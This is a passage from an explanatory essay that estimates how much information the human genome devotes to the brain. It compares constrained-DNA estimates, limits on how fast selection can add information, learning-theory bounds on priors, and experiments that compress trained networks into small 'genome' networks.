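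Humans and mice share about 69 million constrained letters, or 2.2% of the human genome. Humans and dogs share about 101 million, and humans and horses about 111 million. The total rises as the relatives get closer because sequences gain and lose functions over time. Rands and colleagues estimate that half of the constrained sequence outside protein-coding genes has turned over in about the last 130 million years. A comparison with mice therefore misses whatever became important in our lineage after it separated from theirs. To correct for this, Rands and colleagues fitted a decay curve to each class of sequence and extended it back to zero divergence, as if comparing humans with themselves. This gave 253 million letters, or 8.2% of the genome, with a confidence interval of 7.1% to 9.2%.

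More than half of that figure is extrapolated. When comparing humans with another species, the most that either of their two methods found was about 121 million letters, for the rhinoceros. They acknowledge that they may have overestimated the rate of turnover, which would inflate the total, and that their confidence interval doesn't allow for this.

Other methods give similar results. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* (2010) compared the human genome with those of 33 other mammals and found about 7% of it in constrained elements. The Zoonomia project aligned the genomes of 240 placental mammals, and the figure usually quoted from it is about 11%. Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, instead cite about 13% from a companion paper. They could individually identify only 101 million constrained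 letters, or 3.5% of the genome, using a threshold that should let through about 5% false positives. The 13% and 3.5% figures are compatible because a large set of letters can show less change than expected overall even when the evidence for any one of them is weak.

Comparisons across all mammals also tend to miss sequences that are constrained only in primates. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* describes regulatory elements of this kind, which control when genes are active. In data from 141,456 people, the genes that these elements probably control had fewer disabling mutations than expected, so selection seems to be protecting the elements in humans now.

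At 2 bits per letter, the estimate from Rands and colleagues comes to 63 megabytes, and 13 percent of the letters that Sullivan and colleagues scored comes to 93 megabytes. Both conversions assume that selection allows only one letter at every constrained position, but it often allows more. In a protein-coding gene, the 64 combinations of three letters have only 21 meanings, the 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so three letters carry at most 4.4 bits instead of 6. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, expect constrained regions to hold less than 2 bits per letter, both because of this redundancy and because the proteins that switch genes on and off can bind to slightly different sequences in slightly different places.

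Counting constrained letters can also miss information. Hledík and colleagues define genetic information as the difference between the probability distributions for how a population would evolve with and without selection. If selection completely fixes *n* letters, this gives the expected 2*n* bits. But selection can also affect many positions slightly. In one of their simulations, a population of 40 individuals had a trait influenced by 1,000 sites, each with two variants and under very weak selection. An average site held only 0.088 bits, out of a possible 1, and its variants were nearly as evenly balanced as chance would leave them. Together the sites held 88 bits, and the trait was far from the value expected without selection.

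A search for constraint at single sites would find very little in such a population, so Hledík and colleagues think that parts of the genome without detectable selection might hold a considerable amount of information in total. This means 63 to 93 megabytes is not a strict upper limit, though they don't estimate the additional amount for humans or any other real species.

### Why ENCODE's figure is so much higher

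The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) is a project that catalogues biochemical activity along the human genome. It found that about 80% of the genome shows activity in at least one of its tests. A stretch counts if, for example, a cell copies it into RNA or a protein binds to it. Neither event shows that the stretch matters to the animal. Cells copy whole introns, which they later cut out of the RNA, and Rands and colleagues doubt that copying alone makes an intron functional. They add that the percentage depends on which experiments people run and where they set the statistical cutoffs.

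ENCODE's regions contain a lot of constrained sequence, but it is mixed with unconstrained sequence. Rands and colleagues found constraint in only 19% of the DNA in regions where ENCODE had detected gene-regulating proteins binding. When they counted only protein-coding sequence, the exact motifs that proteins bind, and the short footprints that bound proteins shield from a DNA-cutting enzyme, the total fell to 9% of the genome, close to their own estimate from evolution.

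A letter of the genome that can change with no effect on the animal can't carry inherited information about its brain, even if the DNA around it is biochemically active. ENCODE's 80% measures biochemical activity, so the 600 megabytes it would come to at 2 bits per letter is the wrong figure for the bottleneck argument.

### The brain's share

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made the estimate that people most often repeat in this debate. He started with 750 megabytes, supposed that 90% of the genome is junk, and supposed that 10% of the remainder consists of instructions for wiring the brain:

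750 MB × 10% × 10% = 7.5 MB

He used it to argue that any innate advantage, such as reasoning better about cheats than about an equivalent puzzle with letters and numbers, has to fit into that space.

The first 10% is a round number within the measured range of roughly 7% to 13%. The second 10% is a guess, not based on any measurement of how the constrained genome divides between the brain and everything else. The estimate is directly proportional to the brain's share, so it would fall to about 3.8 megabytes if that share were 5% and rise to about 68 megabytes if it were 90%. The higher share is only a little arbitrary, since by Marcus's figure, given earlier, over 90% of our genes are active in brain development.

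Changing the other inputs as well widens the range somewhat further:

| | Constrained share | Bits per letter | Brain's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.1% | 1 | 5% | 1.3 MB |
| Yudkowsky | 10% | 2 | 10% | 7.5 MB |
| High | 13% | 2 | 90% | 88 MB |

The high result is 66 times the low one. The brain's share accounts for a factor of 18, and the other two inputs together for less than 4. Better measurements of constraint would therefore narrow the estimate only slightly.

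More research on the brain's share of the genome would help, but it wouldn't produce a single correct percentage, because many genes serve both the brain and the rest of the body. Neurons and liver cells both need the enzymes that release energy from food. Even molecules that guide axons can have other jobs. Ephrins, for example, help axons from the retina find their places and also help organise blood vessels.

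Suppose, for illustration, that the constrained genome holds 60 megabytes: 5 used only by the brain, 45 shared by the brain and other organs, and 10 unrelated to the brain. Writing down everything needed to grow a brain would take 50 megabytes, but adding a brain to existing instructions for the rest of the body would take only 5. Either figure could fairly be called "the information for the brain". The high assumption in the table is closer to the 50, and the low one is closer to the 5.

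The shared part counts toward how much evolved information a working brain relies on, but mostly not toward how much evolution could adjust in the brain without disturbing the rest of the animal, because a change to that part also has to suit other organs, such as the liver. Yudkowsky's phrase "neural wiring algorithms" suggests that he meant the second, narrower quantity, for which 7.5 megabytes is a reasonable guess.

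Regulatory DNA is easier than genes to divide between the brain and other organs, since one stretch may switch a gene on in the brain while another switches the same gene on elsewhere. But it is only partly understood. About a quarter of the sequence that Rands and colleagues infer to be constrained falls outside all the categories of functional DNA they considered, and nobody can assign it to the brain or any other organ until its function is known.

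#### Kurzweil's estimate

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil reached 25 megabytes by a different route. In 2010 he started with about 800 megabytes for the whole genome and said that removing repetition with lossless compression, which allows exact recovery of the original, would reduce it to about 50. He assigned half of that to the brain and compared that half to a million lines of computer code.

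Kurzweil's compression step can't work as he described it. Storing three billion letters in 50 megabytes leaves about 0.13 bits per letter. Repeated sequences do compress, but old copies have picked up different mutations, and lossless compression has to record every difference. Sequence that has drifted at random barely compresses. Reaching 50 megabytes would require discarding most of the genome as nonfunctional, which isn't lossless compression. His figure is still close to the 63 megabytes in the constrained part of the genome, apparently by luck. He guessed that the brain's share is half, just as Yudkowsky guessed a tenth.

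Biologists objected mainly to how he used the number. PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, replied that the genome can't be read as a program for the brain, because its products work through interactions among proteins, cells and their surroundings that no one can predict from the sequence alone. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a million lines of code would make the brain easy to simulate, but a weaker one to the estimate itself, because physics, as noted above, can't account for the inherited differences between species.

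### How fast selection can add information

Selection adds information to a genome by making some outcomes more likely than they would be by chance. Motoo Kimura, a population geneticist, calculated how fast selection could add information in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960) and again in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured information as the negative logarithm of the probability of the outcome arising by chance.

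A simple case shows how the calculation works. Suppose a useful gene variant is present in a fraction *p* of the population. Without selection, the chance that it eventually takes over is *p*, so when selection makes it take over, the gain is log₂(1/*p*) bits. Meanwhile, the population pays a cost, because members without the variant leave fewer descendants. If the variant has an advantage *s*, average fitness falls short of the best by *s*(1 − *p*) in each generation, and the variant spreads at the rate *sp*(1 − *p*). Adding up the shortfall over the whole takeover gives ln(1/*p*), whatever the value of *s*. Dividing one by the other gives Kimura's formula:

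H = Lₑ / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 Lₑ

Here H is the information gained per generation and Lₑ is the substitutional load, the fitness lost per generation in replacing old variants with better ones. For example, a variant that starts in one individual out of 1,024 yields 10 bits for a total load of about 6.9.

Kimura put the load at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He derived that value from the hypothesis that populations evolve to minimize their total load. He then estimated that higher animals had accumulated about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, since the start of the Cambrian 500 million years ago. At 0.29 bits per generation, that requires an average generation of roughly a year and a half.

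Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 and defended it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). If a mating pair has N offspring on average, he argues, the species can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. That is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. The limit applies to information visible in an animal's traits. For example, a species gains one bit if half its members have blue eyes and later all of them do. All traits share the limit, so he expects the design of the brain to gain less than 1 bit per generation.

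#### Why sex might raise the limit

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model with a far higher limit. Each individual has a genome of G bits, each good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. According to Worden's summary, the population gains about 1 bit per generation if variation comes only from mutation. With recombination, the shuffling of parents' genes in sexual reproduction, it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation.

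The difference comes from how much fitness varies. In a population of random genomes with G = 10^8, individuals typically differ from the average by about 5,000 good bits. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 4,000. Without recombination, the descendants of the best few genomes soon take over, the variation disappears, and further progress depends on new mutations. Recombination restores most of the variation by mixing good bits from different parents, so the next round of selection can raise the average by almost as much.

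Worden objects that the effects of genes on fitness don't add up like this. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one of its enzymes fails, and one wrong detail can ruin a complex organ, so he thinks fitness is at least multiplicative. He also objects that MacKay counts "good" bits without defining information in a way an observer could measure.

Mild multiplicative effects would make little difference in MacKay's model, because survival depends only on rank, and ranking individuals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. Evolution would be slower if changes helped only alongside particular other changes, as happens in protein folding, because recombination breaks up good combinations as well as creating them. How closely real evolution resembles MacKay's model depends on how much of it works through many small, nearly independent effects.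 Genome-wide studies find many traits with this structure today, but that doesn't show that new organs evolved the same way.

#### A general bound

Hledík and colleagues derived a limit that doesn't require MacKay's assumption about fitness. Producing the next generation of N individuals takes kN choices of a parent, where k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction with selection on both parents. Selection biases these choices. The cost of selection, C, measures in bits how far a biased choice differs from an unbiased one, and it grows with the variation in fitness. The information gained in one generation can't exceed

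k × N × C

This is larger than the earlier limits by a factor of about the population size, N. Hledík and colleagues explain that the earlier results describe strong selection, which is inefficient. In the extreme case, only carriers of a new variant reproduce, so the variant takes over in one generation and selection gains just one bit per unit of cost. Most of that cost comes from forcing the variant to spread in a way that would be improbable by chance. When selection is weak, variants become more or less common by chance, and selection only shifts the odds of which ones eventually take over. This can yield up to N bits per unit of cost.

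As an example, they take an effective population of 10,000, meaning that chance affects it as it would an idealised population of that size. With two parents and a cost of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. In a million generations that makes 6 × 10^8 bits, or 75 megabytes, a tenth of the human genome's raw capacity. (A cost of 0.03 corresponds to a variance in relative fitness of about 0.04. The paper prints 0.018, apparently because it uses the base-10 logarithm of 2 where the formula needs the natural one.)

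They think this probably didn't happen. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and selection that changed direction would have undone earlier gains. Real populations may stay far below the upper bound.

#### Keeping what selection has gained

Copying errors constantly damage information already in the genome, so there may also be a limit on how much selection can maintain. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate this limit. He assumed that every harmful mutation eventually leads to one death, that selection in mammals supplies about 1 bit of information per generation, and that copying introduces one error per 10^8 letters. He concluded that selection could maintain at most 10^8 meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes.

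Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check his calculation, and the results didn't match. Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and reported that the amount of information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled the amount. Yudkowsky added a note saying readers should regard his calculation as having failed.

Later theory suggests that the inverse-square relationship in the simulations is real. Hledík and colleagues give a formula for the information maintained per unit of cost under weak selection with recombination. It is N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)], where N is the population size and μ is the mutation rate. When Nμ is large, this becomes 1/(4μ²), the same relationship. For a human-like population of 10,000 and a mutation rate of 10^−8, the formula gives about 10^12 bits per unit of cost, far more than the genome can hold. It assumes that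 sites don't interfere with one another, so it doesn't show that humans maintain nearly that much. But it removes the main reason to believe in a 25-megabyte ceiling.

### What humans could have gained since the split from chimpanzees

These limits also apply to human evolution since the split from chimpanzees. Carter (2010), in *Hominid evolution*, uses a human generation of about 20 years. If the split happened six million years ago, a common round figure, about 300,000 generations have passed in the human lineage.

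At Kimura's 0.29 bits per generation, selection could have added 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. At 1 bit per generation, which is Worden's limit for four offspring per pair, it could have added 37.5 kilobytes. With the values that Hledík and colleagues use in their example, the ceiling is 300,000 × 600 = 1.8 × 10^8 bits, or 22.5 megabytes. (MacKay's rate is no use over this long a period. At 10^4 bits per generation, a genome of 10^8 bits would have nothing left to improve after about 10,000 generations.)

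Each figure covers the whole body. Worden concludes that the human brain has gained very little new design information in the last two million years compared with what the mammalian brain already contained. By his limit, it would have gained less than 12.5 kilobytes. His conclusion depends on that low limit. The ceiling from Hledík and colleagues is 600 bits per generation, which over the same period would allow three times as much information as Yudkowsky estimates for the brain's entire share. This ceiling therefore can't rule out even a large rewrite of the brain's instructions.

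The turnover rate that Rands and colleagues measured offers a rough check. They put the half-life of constrained sequence outside protein-coding genes at 127 million years, so about 3.2% of it should turn over in six million years. Applying that rate to all 253 million constrained letters gives about 8 million letters that became constrained on the human lineage, or 2 megabytes at 2 bits per letter.

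That figure could overstate the amount of new information, because a new binding site often replaces an old one and does the same job. It could also be too low, because it leaves out changes within sequence that was already constrained and sites under selection too weak to detect. If it is roughly right, Worden's conclusion holds even without his speed limit, since two megabytes for all organs combined is a small fraction of the constrained genome. Human brains would then differ from other apes' brains mostly through modest changes to instructions that both inherited, although a small change to a wiring rule can have large effects.

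### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Size | What it measures | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity, counting Zador's 3 billion letters at 2 bits each | 750 MB | The most that the human genome's letters could encode | Every letter matters and is independent of the others |
| ENCODE | 600 MB (80%) | DNA with some biochemical activity | Activity implies a function |
| Sullivan and colleagues, citing Zoonomia | 93 MB (13%) | Letters that have changed unusually little across mammals | Each constrained letter carries a full 2 bits |
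| Rands and colleagues | 63 MB (8.2%) | Sequence that selection now protects from insertions and deletions | The turnover curve holds all the way back to zero divergence |
| Kurzweil | 25 MB | The brain's half of a compressed genome | Lossless compression can shrink the genome sixteenfold |
| Yudkowsky, brain's share | 7.5 MB | Instructions for wiring the brain | The brain's share is 10% |
| The same, low and high assumptions | 1.3 to 88 MB | From sequence specific to the brain to nearly everything it uses | One can divide the genome between brain and body |
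| Yudkowsky, maintenance limit (withdrawn) | 25 MB | The most that selection can protect from copying errors | Every harmful mutation costs one death |
| Kimura, since the Cambrian | 12.5 MB | Information gained in 500 million years | The load is 0.199 and selection follows the costly route |
| Kimura's rate, since the chimpanzee split | 11 KB | Information gained on the human lineage | As above |
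| Worden's limit, since the split | 37.5 KB | The most that visible traits could have gained | Weak selection on many genes gives no advantage |
| Hledík and colleagues' bound, since the split | 22.5 MB | The most that selection could have added | Selection stayed weak, steady and efficient throughout |
| Turnover rate, since the split | 2 MB | Sequence that became constrained on the human lineage | Newly constrained sequence carries new information |

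## What a small prior is worth to a learner

Estimates of the usable prior run from about 1 to 88 megabytes, while listing the brain's connections would take hundreds of terabytes. A prior this small can still be valuable, because its value depends on how much experience it saves the learner rather than how many bits it takes to write down. A rule of a few words can save millions of examples, which makes it more valuable than a gigabyte of random letters that saves none.

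### One rule, 50 million fewer weights

Convolutional networks, the image-recognition design mentioned earlier, show how much a short rule can do. Take a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 3,072 numbers in all. Suppose the network's first layer turns it into 16 feature maps. Each map is a 32 by 32 grid of units that marks where some feature, such as a vertical edge, appears. That makes 16,384 units, and if every unit connects to every number in the picture, the layer needs

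3,072 × 16,384 = 50,331,648 weights.

A convolutional layer adds two restrictions. First, each unit connects only to the 3 by 3 patch of pixels around its position, which with three colours gives it 27 inputs. This alone reduces the total to 442,368 weights, ignoring the picture's borders. Second, all the units in a map share the same 27 weights, because an edge looks much the same wherever it is. Sixteen maps therefore need only 432 weights.

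The restrictions reduce the number of weights in the layer by a factor of about 117,000. At 32 bits per weight, training has to set less than 2 kilobytes of weights instead of 201 megabytes. The reduction is greater for larger images, because the shared filters stay the same size.

Writing the rule down takes very little space. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) mentions a vision model that was close to the best of its time and fits in 280 characters of code. At one byte per character, that is about 1/27,000 of Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes. This comparison makes the code look a little smaller than it is, because the code calls on a large software library, much as the genome relies on physics.

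The restrictions help because they match the structure of pictures. Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of every picture in the same way. A fully connected network learns just as well, since its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. The convolutional layer still has 432 weights, but its patches now contain unrelated pixels, so it loses the benefit of processing neighbouring pixels together. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also attributes the advantage of convolution to a correct assumption about images and not simply to having fewer weights. Zador considers convolution the kind of innate constraint we would expect evolution to produce in animals.

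### How many examples a learner needs

The Occam bound, a result from learning theory, relates the number of rules a learner can choose from to the number of examples it needs. Suppose there are 2^K candidate rules, so that K bits are enough to identify one, and the list of candidates doesn't depend on the data. The learner sees m independent examples and picks a rule that gets all of them right. The bound limits how often that rule is likely to be wrong on new examples from the same source.

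Consider one bad candidate, with an error rate above ε. It gets a single example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^K bad candidates, so the chance that any of them gets through is at most 2^K × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of being misled that we will accept, and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

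error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

The number of examples needed grows with K rather than with the number of candidates. At a 10% error rate, doubling the list requires only about seven more examples.

Shuvaev and colleagues used a network with 636,010 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits. They generated nearly all of those numbers with a set of small networks that together have only 1,973 adjustable numbers. The table assumes 32 bits per number and a δ of 1%.

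| | Adjustable numbers | K | Examples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 636,010 | 20,352,320 bits | about 141 million |
| Small networks that generate it | 1,973 | 63,136 bits | about 438,000 |

Both figures are far too pessimistic. Shuvaev and colleagues had 60,000 training images, and with ordinary training the full network misclassified about 2% of new digits. For that many images, the bound on its error is 23,500%, which guarantees nothing. For the generated network, the bound is 73%, but the actual error was 6%.

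Strictly, the bound applies only to networks that make no mistakes on their training images, and the generated network almost certainly makes some. Goldblum and colleagues give a version that allows such mistakes and limits the gap between the error on training examples and the error on new ones to √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2m). For that limit to fall below 10 percentage points, the generated network would need about 2.2 million training examples.

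The bound is loose partly because it adds up the risk from every candidate as if each were a separate way to go wrong, even though many settings of the weights give nearly the same answers. For example, changing the last few of a weight's 32 bits rarely matters. The bound also has to hold for every possible source of data, including ones much harder than handwritten digits.

The calculation also treats all the candidates as equally plausible. Goldblum and colleagues drop this assumption by having the learner give each rule h a probability P(h) before it sees any data, and replacing K ln 2 with ln(1/P(h)). This term is smaller for rules that were more plausible at the start, and the list of candidates can even be infinite. A prior can therefore help a learner a lot without ruling anything out. In one of their examples, they fit curves with many adjustable coefficients but penalize the higher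 powers more heavily. The result is at least as good as fitting a simple curve when there are few data points, and at least as good as fitting a complicated one when there are many.

### The genome comes before the experience

K in the bound measures a choice made using the data. Evolution chooses among genomes using the lives of an animal's ancestors, so the genome's bits count towards K in the outer loop. An individual animal doesn't choose its genome, so its own K is the amount of choice the genome leaves for experience to settle. We therefore can't conclude from the small size of a genome alone that the animal will generalise well.

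An animal might have to learn which berries are safe. If berries differ in 20 yes-or-no features, such as being red or growing near water, there are 1,048,576 kinds. If any combination of safe and poisonous kinds is possible, K is 1,048,576 bits, one for each kind, and the animal learns nothing about one kind by tasting another. To get its error down to 10%, it would have to taste 80% of the kinds and guess the rest.

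Now suppose its genome builds in the assumption that a single feature determines whether a berry is poisonous. That leaves 40 candidates, since each of the 20 features could mean either safe or poisonous. By the bound, 83 berries are enough for 10% error at the same 1% risk. With another five or six bits, the genome could also specify the feature and its meaning, and the animal wouldn't need to taste any berries.

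But if red berries are safe only when they grow near water, none of the 40 candidates is right. More tasting can show the animal that its assumption is wrong, but it can't lead the animal to the correct rule. So the prior has to leave few enough possibilities for the animal to settle between them in its lifetime, and the correct one has to be among them. Genome length doesn't determine whether either condition is met. A short genome could specify a general learning rule and leave almost everything to be learned, while a long one could leave almost nothing to learn because it specifies one behaviour in great detail.

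### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no prior helps in every possible world. Goldblum and colleagues describe David Wolpert's version, in which every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen examples right, averaged over every possible way of sorting things into two classes. In the berry example, whatever the animal has tasted so far, a new kind is safe in half of the possible worlds and poisonous in the other half. Zador cites a different version, in which every learner has some source of data that it handles badly.

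Goldblum and colleagues reply that nearly all the worlds in the average, unlike ours, have no pattern. For instance, at most one in 512 strings of bits has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Real data have descriptions much shorter than the data, so a general preference for simple rules helps with many different problems.

Goldblum and colleagues tested how far a preference for simplicity goes by arranging tables of data, including records of airline delays, as if they were pictures and giving them to convolutional networks. The networks did well, even though the tables have no spatial structure and the networks' built-in assumption about neighbouring pixels is therefore wrong for them. A version of the Occam bound that rewards simplicity explained nearly all of their accuracy. A prior that is wrong in one respect can evidently still be useful in another. Goldblum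 and colleagues also found that GPT-2, an early language model, favours simple, repetitive sequences even before training, when its weights are random, so its architecture already provides this preference.

### Does the advantage last as data grow?

A learner with enough data might learn what a prior would have supplied. The usual evidence for this is the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and lets every patch use information from every other. It starts with almost no information about which patches are neighbours. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) trained vision transformers and convolutional networks on random subsets of about 300 million labelled pictures. Of two models that needed similar amounts of computation, the transformer did much worse after training on 9 million pictures and better after 90 million or more. Dosovitskiy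 and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". The transformer had partly learned what convolution builds in, since patches that lie close together ended up with similar position codes and some units in the early layers attended mainly to nearby patches.

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) later trained a more modern convolutional design on about 4 billion pictures. It reached 90.4% on ImageNet, a standard test of picture recognition, about the same as the best vision transformers with comparable computing budgets. They point out that many earlier comparisons used weak convolutional networks. So the advantage of convolution disappears with enough pictures, but it is doubtful that convolution becomes a handicap.

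Convolutional networks keep their advantage when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine and manufacturing. *X-Distill* (2026), a paper on robot learning, calls this advantage crucial. *IBiT* (2025) reports that vision transformers become significantly more accurate on small datasets when assumptions similar to convolution's are built back into them.

The kind of task matters too. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) trained both designs on 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans and tested them on 108 datasets. The convolutional model was better at outlining organs and lesions, and the transformer was better at classifying whole scans and writing reports. They conclude that large-scale training accentuates these differences. Their dataset has far fewer than 90 million images, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because each scan contains far more data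 than a photograph.

The best counterexample to the idea that priors fade comes from chemistry. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Engineers can build this symmetry into a network (an *equivariant* network) or train an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data (data augmentation). *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on a problem with colliding rigid bodies. With enough passes through the data, augmentation made up for the ordinary network's need for more examples, but the equivariant network was still better at every amount of compute tested.

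Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage can even grow. They trained several designs on up to 34 million molecular samples and fitted the error to a power law,

L = F × C^(−γ)

where C is the amount of computation. People often assume that a better design lowers F and leaves γ alone, so that one network's error stays a fixed multiple of the other's. Here γ itself was larger for designs with more symmetry built in. To see what that does, take made-up values of 0.2 and 0.3. With a thousand times more computation, the error falls by a factor of 4 in one case and 8 in the other. Penalising the ordinary network for errors on rotated molecules did not seem to give the same benefit. The experiments used models that fit on a single graphics processor, and standard transformers were too unstable to include, so the trend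 might not continue at much larger scales.

Engineers are nevertheless moving away from built-in symmetry in some large projects. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, which dropped the equivariant design of AlphaFold 2. Augmentation is simpler and takes less compute, and at that scale it performs about as well. It still depends on a prior, because someone has to know that rotation makes no difference before rotating the training data. The same knowledge enters through the data instead of the architecture.

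*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes recent results in which augmentation is more accurate with little data, while a form of built-in symmetry improves faster as data increase. Convolution is usually said to show the reverse, with the built-in assumption helping most when data are scarce, and the tutorial calls for more systematic comparisons. One possible explanation is that the symmetry of forces is exact, so a learner gains nothing by breaking it, however much data it has. Convolution's assumption is only roughly true, since sky, for example, is usually at the top of a photograph, so a learner with enough data gains by breaking it.

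Animals often have to manage with very few examples. Zador mentions a system for answering questions about pictures that trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child asking one question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to ask that many. A newly hatched spider has to hunt straight away. Children get much more unlabelled experience, so the comparison shows only that they have few labelled examples. This suggests that a fair comparison for innate priors is with networks trained on little labelled data, where built-in assumptions have usually helped most.

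### Zador's hypothesis

Zador proposes that a small genome can hold a valuable prior and that its small size makes the prior better. A very flexible learner has high variance, so its answers change a lot with the particular examples it sees. A rigid learner has high bias and makes the same errors whatever examples it sees. Zador suggests that the limited genome shifts the balance from variance towards bias. The bottleneck may select for more generic wiring and learning rules, which are more likely to work in new situations.

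Shuvaev and colleagues write this as a quantity to minimise:

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

G is the genome, E₀(G) is the network's error before it has any experience, H(G) is the information in the genome, and λ is the penalty per bit. A large λ removes details that reduce the error only slightly. Losing those details helps the descendants if they reflect accidents of the ancestors' circumstances, but hurts if they are useful. Tightening the bottleneck should therefore help up to a point and then do harm, but the formula doesn't determine where real genomes fall relative to that point.

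This is still a hypothesis, and the Occam bound supports only a small part of it. The bound implies that if evolution picks a genome from a limited set and that genome does well over many lives, it will probably do well in later lives under the same conditions. The bound does not cover new tasks or a changed environment, where generic rules are supposed to help.

It is also unclear whether the genome's length is what limits the number of instructions it carries. Selection protects only around a tenth of the human genome, so there seems to be room for more. The genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain, but it could still fill up with overly specific rules. Mutation might do more than length to prevent this, because it gradually destroys any instruction whose benefit is too small for selection to preserve. That would also act as a regularizer, but a longer genome wouldn't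 necessarily weaken it. The marbled lungfish's enormous genome is weak evidence for Zador's view because its length doesn't show how much of it selection protects.

A good test would compare networks trained on the same data with and without a bottleneck, using both new examples and new tasks. It would need bottlenecks of several sizes, to see whether performance peaks at an intermediate size, and some networks with an ordinary regularizer, to see whether compression into a genome has any benefit beyond that of ordinary regularization.

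## Experiments that compress trained networks into a small genome

A small genome could produce a capable brain if good wiring has a short description. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this on artificial networks in 2024. They trained networks on standard tasks, compressed the weights into a much smaller network that represented the genome, and measured how well the networks rebuilt from it performed before any further training.

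Other researchers had already used one network to generate the weights of another. In 2009, Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci introduced HyperNEAT, which evolves a small network that takes the positions of two neurons and returns the strength of their connection. In 2016, Ha, Dai and Le trained weight-generating networks by gradient descent and called them hypernetworks. Shuvaev and colleagues also used gradient descent, but they alternated between training the large network and rebuilding it from the small one.

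### The algorithm

The phenotype network, or p-network, performs the task. To recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, it uses 784 input units (one per pixel), 800 hidden units and 10 output units. Each unit has a label of ten binary digits, which Shuvaev and colleagues compare to the presence or absence of ten molecular tags on a cell.

The genomic network, or g-network, takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every connected pair produces all the weights in a layer. Each of the two layers of connections has its own g-network, and a third g-network generates the hidden units' thresholds.

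Training repeats this cycle 500 times:

1. The p-network trains briefly on its task, using 10,000 digit images, a sixth of the training set.
2. The g-networks train to reproduce the p-network's new weights from the labels.
3. The g-networks regenerate all the weights they encode, and these replace the trained ones at the start of the next cycle.

Compressing a fully trained network once might not work, because its weights may have no pattern that a small g-network can reproduce. In the repeated cycle, the p-network starts each round with weights that the g-network can generate, and training changes them only a little before the next compression. This is meant to produce weights that are both useful and compressible.

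Deeper networks needed an extra step. An untrained g-network generated such poor weights that the p-network's units returned zero, which left gradient descent with nothing to work on. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore mixed the p-network's trained weights with the generated ones:

Wₙ = ε Wₙ₋₁ + (1 − ε) W̃ₙ₋₁, with ε = exp(−n/20)

Here W is the trained weights, W̃ is the generated weights, and n is the cycle number. The trained weights make up 95% of the mix in the first cycle, 37% in the twentieth, and less than 1% by the hundredth.

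The formal objective, given earlier, is the error before training plus a penalty on genome size. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues chose a size for the g-network and tried to get the lowest error at that size. The first training step reduces the p-network's error on its task, and the second reduces the mismatch between generated and trained weights, so neither step directly minimises the error before training.

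### How well the regenerated networks perform

The table gives results for digits, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories), the video game BeamRider, and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The image scores are for pictures outside the training set.

| Task | p-network parameters | g-network parameters | Compression | Random weights | Innate performance | After full training |
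|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 10% | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 10% | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 10% | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 10% | 56% | 89% |
| BeamRider | 3.3 million | about 900 | about 3,500-fold | about half the trained score | near the trained score | (reference) |
| HalfCheetah | 6,092 | about 1,200 | 4.9-fold | no forward movement | near the trained score | (reference) |

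The innate scores require a lot of training. On CIFAR-10, each cycle includes ten passes through the training set, and the g-networks result from 5,000 passes in total. A new p-network starts at 76% because of this earlier training in the outer loop. This is expected if the outer loop stands for evolution, but it means that the bottleneck has not reduced the total training needed to solve the task.

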